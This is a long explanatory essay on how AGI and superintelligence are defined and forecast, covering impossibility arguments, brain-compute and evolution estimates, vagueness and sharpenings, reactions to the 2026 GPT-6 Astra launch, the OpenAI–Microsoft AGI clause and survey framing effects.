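Most definitions of AGI also count only what a system can do, so forecasters who use them can ignore the Chinese room. A forecaster whose definition requires understanding would need a test that a fluent speaker passes and the room fails. It is hard to see what that test could be, because the room and the speaker produce the same notes.

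### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Going by the summary that Rapaport (2023) gives in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
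3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

In a complex system, what happens next depends on much more than the last step or two, and averaging over time loses information. Landgrebe and Smith think this also defeats machine learning. A model needs training examples that are typical of the situations it will face, and they say that human conversation has no fixed distribution to draw such examples from.

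Rapaport, a computer scientist, rejects the claim that engineers must emulate the brain. Most AI researchers want a machine that does what people do, by whatever method works. People also differ from each other, so the machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the known kinds of mathematical model fail, not that no other kind could work. For example, they list only three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he names several more. He also thinks they set the standard too high. They want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but a car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be good enough for most people.

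The claim that an emulation has to predict the brain's behaviour is doubtful too. Nobody can predict the weather in Paris two months from now, but a weather model can still produce a realistic storm. An emulation would soon think different thoughts from the original, but it could still be just as intelligent.

### Whether learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. They don't deny that a computer could think like a person in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and claim to prove that nobody can create human-like AI in practice by training it on data.

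Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect data on how people behave in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr Ingenia's task is to find a program, below a certain length, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. They argue that this is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too fast with the complexity of the situations for any computer to keep up. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

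*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains how the proof works and where it fails. The proof starts from a puzzle that computer scientists consider intractable. The solver sees strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. A fast learning method that worked on every source of examples would solve the puzzle, because the solver could run it and check whether the resulting program beat guessing. So if the puzzle is intractable, no fast method works on every source.

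Dr Ingenia's method, however, only has to work on one source, human behaviour. The proof uses no facts about people, so if it were sound, it would also show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Computers have classified ImageNet photographs well since 2012.

Human behaviour is full of patterns that a learning method can use. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. By contrast, nobody can find a usable pattern in the output of a good encryption program. LeCun's argument from the no-free-lunch theorem has the same weakness. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory is mainly about methods that solve every case of a problem, and so tells us little about the practical limits of AI.

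To repair the proof, someone would first have to define "human-like" behaviour mathematically. Forecasters can manage with a rougher definition, so vagueness is a bigger problem for people trying to prove that AGI is out of reach than for people estimating when it will arrive.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that a machine can learn to behave like a person. Whether it can is an empirical question, and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that training can go further than van Rooij and colleagues expected.

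### An example in place of a definition

Thousands of years before anyone could define gold as the element with 79 protons, people could hold up a gold ring and ask whether something else was made of the same stuff. The argument from the brain gives forecasters a target in the same way. General intelligence is what human brains have, and an AGI is an artefact that has it too.

The example also shows that the target is coherent, unlike "the largest number", because about eight billion brains have general intelligence in this sense.

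How much the example of the brain settles depends on how closely the machine resembles a brain. A perfect emulation of a bookkeeper would have all her abilities and weaknesses, so nobody would need a list of tasks to see that it had reached her level. But Shulman and Bostrom think close emulations may be the only machines that will ever be at human level in every field, because other software is already far above that level in many.

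When a machine differs from the brain, somebody has to decide which similarities to the brain count. Brass looks like gold but is less dense, and chemists eventually worked out why density is a better guide than colour. Nobody has yet made a comparable discovery about general intelligence. The brain therefore gives forecasters a target, but no scale for measuring how close a different sort of machine has come and no threshold for deciding when it has reached the target.

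### Why the argument gives no date

People had always watched birds fly, but the Wright brothers didn't fly until 1903. In 1800, birds were just as good a proof that flight was possible as they were in 1900, so nobody could use them to work out how long it would take. In the same way, brains can't be used to work out how far away general AI is. Chalmers collected several people's predictions of when machines would match or overtake human intelligence, and added his own.

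| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | An explosion of machine intelligence by 2021 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 |
| David Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI probably by 2100, but surprising before 2040 |

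The dates that Good and Yudkowsky predicted have passed. A forecaster who uses the brain to estimate a date has to measure something, usually computing power.

### The brain's computing power

A human brain has a little under 100 billion neurons. The computing needed to simulate it depends on how much detail each neuron requires. Shulman and Bostrom give figures for a single neuron, which can be multiplied by the number of neurons to get a figure for the whole brain.

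| Model of a neuron | Calculations per second, one neuron | Calculations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Realistic, with many separate parts | 1 to 10 billion | 10^20 to 10^21 |

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on how much computing power would match the brain's performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 calculations per second would be enough, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed.

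That leaves a lot of room for disagreement about dates. Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012 that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a computer that can do 10^21 calculations per second would arrive about 40 years after one that can do 10^15.

Computing power alone is also not enough for AGI. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, does about 10^15 simple calculations per second. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a single chip could have matched a brain since then, but nobody knows what program to run on it. Chalmers warned in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide.

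### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this problem by estimating how much computation it would take to find the right program through training. Her 2020 draft report was about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Cotra used several biological quantities as guides. One of the lowest was the computing a brain does while a person grows up, which comes to 10^24 calculations at 10^15 per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest was the computing done by every nervous system in evolutionary history, about 10^41 calculations. Other estimates, based on how much training a neural network the size of a brain might need, fell in between.

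She weighted each of these by how plausible she found it. She then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast training methods would improve, and how much companies would spend. The result was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved that date up to about 2040. Her non-biological assumptions had changed in those two years, and one reason for the earlier date was that she had adopted a somewhat lower bar for what would count as transformative. Her forecast therefore depended partly on that definition, even though it was based on biology.

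The lowest quantities of computation have already proved too low for the methods companies use. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, about twenty times as many as a brain performs while growing up, yet GPT-4 scored only 27% on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues based on the abilities of a well-educated adult.

### Repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10^24 neurons in total, and other animals might raise this to 10^25. To simulate these neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to do between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations per second, depending on the model of a neuron. The figures they list seem to give 10^34 for the lower end. The most powerful supercomputer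 at the time could do 10^16.

Engineers could skip much of this work. They have electricity, so they don't need to evolve a way for cells to get energy, and they could select only for intelligence, whereas evolution also selected for resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought such savings might reduce the computing required by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and had no way to tell which. If computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years, they would become powerful enough 134 years sooner with the largest saving than with the smallest.

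### Why observers always find that they evolved

Repeating evolution might not even work, because intelligence may have evolved the first time only through extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would notice that evolution had produced them and might conclude that it was easy. But intelligent beings would notice the same thing whether it was easy or hard, so the observation doesn't show that it was easy.

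The possibility that brains were unlikely to evolve doesn't undermine the conclusion that AGI is possible, because brains exist. It does weaken Chalmers's inference from "evolution did it" to "people can do it before long". His argument from emulation is less vulnerable to this objection, because engineers who copy a brain don't have to repeat the search that produced it.

How much the problem matters depends on an unsettled dispute about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows all this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms, and wonders how the coin landed.

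On one view, the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she had been picked at random from all the people God created. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. A second view adds the self-indication assumption, that her existence is evidence that many people exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before she sees her room number. The two effects cancel, so on this view she should think heads and tails equally likely.

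The self-sampling assumption implies that human existence is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, because all observers live on planets where it evolved, whether that is easy or hard. Adding the self-indication assumption makes human existence overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

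Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, argues that people who think brains are physical but that producing human-level language is intractable have to believe one of two things. Either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, or P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe than the unlikely event. The event is less incredible than he suggests, though, if there are enough planets, because it would then probably happen on some of them, and only those planets would have anyone to observe it.

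Someone who rejects the self-indication assumption can still look to other animals for evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but not that anything similar evolved in other lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence separately from people. Evolution therefore probably didn't need much luck to get from a wormlike animal to one as intelligent as a crow.

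Evolution may have needed luck to produce neurons, which crows, people and other intelligent animals all inherited from the same ancestor. It may also have needed luck to get from a crow's intelligence to a person's, since no other animal has reached human level. Engineers already have fairly good models of single neurons, so they should worry more about the step from a crow to a person.

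## Where general intelligence and superintelligence begin

General intelligence appeared somewhere between the wormlike ancestor that people share with octopuses and people today. It is unlikely to have appeared in a single baby whose parents both lacked it. Each generation was about as clever as the one before, yet people today are clearly different from that ancestor.

### The heap puzzle

Historians usually credit this kind of puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either. The same reasoning works for machines:

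1. A pocket calculator is not generally intelligent.
2. Adding one small skill never turns a system that is not generally intelligent into one that is.
3. So no system is generally intelligent, however many skills engineers add to it.

The argument also works in reverse. A machine with all of a person's skills is generally intelligent, and taking away one small skill never changes that, so a calculator is generally intelligent too. The two conclusions contradict each other, so something is wrong with the reasoning.

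Skills may not be like grains, which are all alike, because one skill can bring many others with it. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs. He doesn't count it as general, because it might be unable to handle an unfamiliar problem or to use in one field what it learned in another. Adding the ability to learn might be enough to make it general.

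Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks language was an addition of this sort. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity. A model needs a lot of knowledge about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word of a text well. In people, language and reasoning can be separated, since some patients who lose the use of words through brain damage can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation.

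Even if he is right, no machine masters language or learning all at once. A program that needs a million examples to learn a game is a poor learner, and needing one fewer would not change that. The same puzzle therefore applies to how good at learning a system has to be.

### Sharpenings

Supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine worked out in 1975, is probably the most useful account of vagueness for forecasters. A sharpening is an admissible way of making a vague term exact. To be admissible, it has to get the clear cases right, so no sharpening of "bald" can apply to a man with a full head of hair. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and borderline if it is true on some and false on others.

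Suppose there are 1,000 mental tasks, and a system counts as an AGI if it can do at least *t* of them. Suppose also that a reasonable person could set *t* anywhere from 500 to 950. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented.

| System | Tasks it can do | *t* = 500 | *t* = 700 | *t* = 950 | Is it an AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 5 | No | No | No | Definitely not |
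| A current leading model | 700 | Yes | Yes | No | Borderline |
| A system better than every expert at everything | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitely |

This explains what is wrong with the heap argument. Every sharpening has a boundary where one extra task turns a system into an AGI. The second premise is therefore false on every sharpening, which makes it definitely false. But the boundary moves from one sharpening to another, so no particular task definitely makes the difference.

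The same goes for dates. If machines keep improving until they can do all 1,000 tasks, there will definitely be a first AGI, although there may be no particular machine that is definitely the first. A forecaster can therefore be right that AGI will exist by 2040 even if historians never agree on when it arrived.

Some comparisons hold whichever precise definition of AGI we use. If a system that can do 700 tasks is an AGI, so is one that can do those 700 and a hundred more. People who call one model an AGI have to say the same of any later model that is at least as good at everything.

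Critics find it strange that there could definitely be a first AGI when no particular machine is definitely the first. They also object that the range of sharpenings is itself vague, since it is unclear why 500 should be admissible and 499 not. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds instead that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because on either view nobody can identify the exact day AGI arrives.

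### Choices that fix a threshold

A realistic and more precise definition of "AGI" has to specify more than how many tasks a machine must be able to do. Definitions that compare machines with people differ in at least five ways, and in each of these a definition can set an easier or a harder requirement.

| Choice | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Most desk work | Every mental task that people can do |
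| Comparison person | The median adult | The best expert in each field |
| Reliability | Succeeds more often than not | Makes no more mistakes than a careful professional |
| Cost | Any amount | No more than a person would charge |
| Harness | The best general-purpose software available | The same basic software for every model |

Choosing one version in each row gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible thresholds. A system that meets every easier version and none of the harder ones is an AGI by one of these thresholds and fails the other 31. The thresholds are not equally reasonable, but their number helps to explain why sceptics find it so easy to say that AGI hasn't arrived. They need only one requirement that the system fails, while an enthusiast has to defend the easier version of all five.

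Even on a single test, whether GPT-6 Astra passes can depend on the harness or the pass mark. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 62.7% in another, so it would meet a 90% pass mark only in the first. Its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, would be enough if the requirement were a success rate above 50%, but not if it were 90%.

Not all of these choices belong in a definition of intelligence. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2025) looked for the most defensible meaning of AGI and arrived at an "economic definition", which requires a system to be fast, cheap and good enough to compete with an average professional. A machine that was better than every expert at everything but cost a million dollars an hour would often fail this test, yet almost everyone would call it intelligent. A cost condition therefore makes sense in a forecast about jobs, but not in a definition of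 general intelligence.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing about Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

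Brockman doesn't think AGI arrived at an exact moment. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would agree on, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026).

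The term "the AGI era" is easier to defend than "AGI". It could mean the period in which the best systems meet some reasonable definitions of AGI but not others, much as a man can be balding for years before he is bald. In that sense Brockman is right, although the era may well have begun before Astra.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Nvidia supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The article acknowledges that these commercial ties don't make Huang's claim false.

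In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that he did not mention this definition in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remains hypothetical until somebody does it. Founding a billion-dollar company is an odd measure of intelligence, since very few intelligent people have done it, but anyone could check whether it had happened.

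### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and noted that no test is generally accepted. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Another, the Lovelace test, asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. For both tests, AGI Society listed evidence only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

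The comparison also raises the question of which system the claim is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. A company's systems may together be able to do nearly everything even if no single one of them can.

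One of the tests is a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard, but almost no well-educated adult could write that screenplay. The list may still be a good test of something, but a machine could fail it and be more capable than most graduates.

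Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint, that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester, a consultancy, published its own criteria in August 2025, a year before concluding that Astra met them, so nobody can accuse it of choosing a definition to fit the result. The criteria are generous, though. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains, but the first of its four stages requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Many people would call such a system narrow AI.

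### The experts who disagreed

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra had matched all human mental abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he said he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. They probably will, but a few such failures count against Astra only if an AGI has to do every task rather than most tasks.

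Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, instead judges a system by how it learns. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, because it would learn better than people do from less. His objection to Astra could stand even if Astra passed every test that Walsh could think of.

Ben Goertzel said that Astra lacked a creative spark and had done nothing for him that he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. "Human-level" usually means able to do what an expert can do, so the second remark doesn't show that Astra falls short of that level. But it doesn't show that Astra has reached it either, because a system that does nothing Goertzel can't may still be unable to do many things that he can.

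The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience is good evidence about reliability, though GPT-5.6 predates Astra.

Halperin also suggests a test that avoids defining AGI. If investors expected AI to greatly speed up economic growth, interest rates after inflation should rise by roughly one percentage point for each point of extra growth. Those rates have risen three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra added very little. The test measures what investors expect AI to do to the economy, so an AGI that was expensive, or that the law kept out of most jobs, might hardly move interest rates.

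Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim for another reason. OpenAI has described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. She does not believe that Astra is an AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Taken strictly, the lack of a stable definition would also prevent anyone from showing that Astra is not an AGI.

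Most of these people could accept each other's facts, but they apply different versions of the threshold. Brockman's is easier to meet, and Walsh, Bach and Halperin each use a different, harder one.

### Claims that AGI came earlier

If the easier versions are good enough, general AI may have arrived years before Astra. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In 2026, months before Astra existed, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence.

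Toner lists serious claims, made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, that AGI had arrived, alongside others that it was still a decade or more away. She thinks the original ChatGPT of November 2022 was already general in a way no earlier system had been. People coined the term "general-purpose artificial intelligence" rather than call it AGI, as if the two were different.

These claims contradict each other if they are all about the same threshold, because a machine can't be the first AGI in September 2026 if there was one in 2023. They are compatible if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mean a system that can attempt almost any task in words, and Brockman means one that can also operate a computer and finish the work. A 2015 prediction that AGI would arrive by 2025 was right by the first standard but not by the second.

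If the models of 2023 were AGIs, however, then AGI arrived without replacing many workers or discovering much, and most of the effects people wanted to know about when they asked about AGI were still to come.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a precise threshold for AGI because billions of dollars depended on it. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

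The definition in OpenAI's charter, which depends on the phrase "most economically valuable work", was too loose for a contract on this scale. Willison cites a report that a 2023 agreement used the $100 billion profit test instead. That figure was roughly the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. The test is much more exact, but because it concerns the ability to generate profits, people could still dispute whether a system meets it until the profits arrive.

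Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. That month the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration, according to OpenAI (2025). Their revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

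A panel can settle a borderline case as a court does, by giving a ruling that both sides have agreed to accept. But it can't discover a boundary that doesn't exist, and two equally expert panels might rule differently on the same model.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they dropped the AGI trigger, and their new terms (OpenAI, 2026) don't mention AGI. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms.

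| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What ended Microsoft's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | The panel's verification of AGI |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody needs to | The end of 2030, or the cap if OpenAI reaches it first |

Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman later gave a similar account. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the September briefing, where a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

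If he had welcomed reporters to the AGI era a year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know exactly what he meant. By September 2026 the remark had no effect on the published terms, so he could be vague. The companies' choice of fixed dates suggests that they preferred certainty to a definition they might have to dispute, though it doesn't show that AGI is meaningless.

### Where superintelligence begins

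I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good's standard is slightly stricter because he allows no exceptions.

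Some people set the bar for AGI almost as high. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as able to do essentially all human mental tasks at or above the level of top experts. He writes that "no human has this type of intelligence", and that only a large group of top experts would have it, if they could be combined.

Read literally, Good's definition of ultraintelligence probably excludes Aguirre's full AGI, which might do physics only as well as the best physicist. But that AGI would also match the best lawyer, surgeon and composer, so it would be far more capable overall than any person who has ever lived. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is therefore small by Aguirre's definition, and much larger if an AGI only has to match the median adult.

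Aguirre avoids some of the confusion by distinguishing weak, partial and full AGI. He lists OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as examples of weak AGI. Readers who define AGI differently can still see what he thinks has been achieved and what hasn't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use two terms for AI above human level. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes "superhuman" AI as clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, perhaps with a few exceptions. A superintelligence, in their usage, is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it in any domain of practical importance.

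| Term | Compared with | How much better | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Any one person | Far better | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | People | Greatly better | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Full AGI in Keep the Future Human | The top experts in each field | As good or better | Essentially all mental tasks |
| Superhuman AI in If Anyone Builds It | The smartest individuals | Clearly better overall | A wide range of difficult tasks |
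| Superintelligence in If Anyone Builds It | Individuals and groups | People can't compete | Every domain of practical importance |

Whether a definition compares a machine with individuals or with groups can matter a great deal. A machine might be far better than any engineer and still do worse than an aircraft manufacturer that employs 50,000 of them. Such a machine would meet Good's definition of superintelligence but not the last one in the table.

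### Whether "greatly exceeds" is vaguer than "human-level"

"Greatly" seems to add more vagueness. Once someone has measured Anna, "taller than Anna" is exact, but "much taller than Anna" is still vague. In a few fields people could make "greatly" exact. Chess ratings, for example, predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%, so someone could pick either lead as the mark of greatly exceeding the world champion. Nobody has a similar scale for skill at comforting a friend or running a country.

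In some tasks, nothing can greatly exceed human performance. A careful adult can always draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" presumably excludes such tasks, but someone still has to decide which domains are of interest.

"Human-level" is ambiguous because people differ so much. It could mean the level of a median adult or of a Nobel laureate. The phrase "greatly exceeds" in definitions of superintelligence mostly avoids this problem, because the choice of person no longer matters once a system is far better than every laureate. However, it is vaguer about how large the margin must be.

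A vaguer threshold doesn't have to give a wider range of dates. On a hypothetical scale where a typical adult scores 100 and the best expert scores 200, "human-level" could begin anywhere between those scores, and superintelligence, which "greatly exceeds" human ability, could begin anywhere from 400 to 1,600. If machines double their score every year, they will take one year to cross the first range and two years to cross the second. But if machines that match the best experts speed up AI research, so that scores then double every three months, they will cross the second range in six months, half the time they took to cross the first.

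Superintelligence also has clear cases, even though its boundary is vague. On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that there was no exact day on which computers reached human-level chess, but they had certainly reached it by the time they could easily beat the world champion. If a machine surpassed the best humans as decisively in science, business and politics, few people would dispute that it was superintelligent.

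### Rough terms at a distance

Forecasters used these terms long before anyone had to decide whether a particular machine qualified, and some experts objected even then. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* quotes several AI scientists who were asked when human-level AI would arrive. Pat Hayes, a former president of the main American AI society, called the question unanswerable because he did not think the notion was meaningful. Alan Bundy did not think the concept was well formed.

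Muehlhauser replied in 2013 that people often do useful work on things they can't define precisely. He pointed out that people added and multiplied for thousands of years before logicians tried to say what a number is, and that engineers worked on self-driving cars without first agreeing on how much a car must do by itself.

He also offered four possible tests for AGI, which he put in what seemed to be their order of difficulty:

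1. Fool half the judges into thinking it is human in a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures.
2. Go into an unfamiliar American house and make coffee.
3. Enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.
4. Be able to do economically important jobs.

He preferred the last, which came from Nils Nilsson, but he expected to choose a new definition within 20 years, as AGI came closer. The history of computer chess had made him cautious. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect, and Good still thought in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultraintelligence very close. Computers then beat the best players without becoming very capable at anything else.

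Muehlhauser's list supports his caution. Astra can do a good deal of office work and some research mathematics, which belong to the harder end of the list, but it cannot take the coffee test because it has no body. A forecaster who had treated the four tests as successive milestones would now have trouble saying how far Astra has progressed.

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with a drive to the Bay Area, whose borders matter only to someone already near. Suppose passengers leaving New York, about 2,900 miles away, disagree about whether the Bay Area begins at the San Francisco city limits or 60 miles earlier. At 60 miles an hour, they disagree by one hour about a two-day journey. None of them would say that the destination is meaningless or that the direction doesn't matter. Sixty miles from the city limits, however, one passenger will say they have arrived and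 another will say they have an hour left.

This argument is a good defence of people who talked about AGI in 2013, but it is weaker for those who use the term without explanation now. As AI gets closer to AGI, Toner advises naming the specific milestone, such as AI that can do all of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She thinks "superintelligence" is still far enough away to be useful as a rough direction, as AGI was 20 years ago.

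Disputes about how to define AGI are poor evidence that it is near, because Hayes and Bundy rejected the term when Muehlhauser thought AGI was still several decades away. Disputes about whether AGI has already arrived are better evidence, since hardly anyone could have seriously claimed in 2013 that it had. But companies now have money and prestige to gain from making that claim, and some would probably make it a little early.

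## How much the forecast date depends on the definition

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would reach human level. Each researcher got one of two versions of the question. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* quotes both wordings from the survey's first round in 2016.

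The median date for machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For every occupation, it was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later.

Other rounds of the survey had the same problem.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
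|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Between the first and last of these surveys, AI systems learned to write essays and computer programs, and the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 14 years earlier. Changing the question shifted the median date by about five times as much.

### Why the two answers differ

Alexander suspects that most of the researchers had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. Many were specialists, in computer vision for example, who had never thought about human-level AI in these terms. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals".

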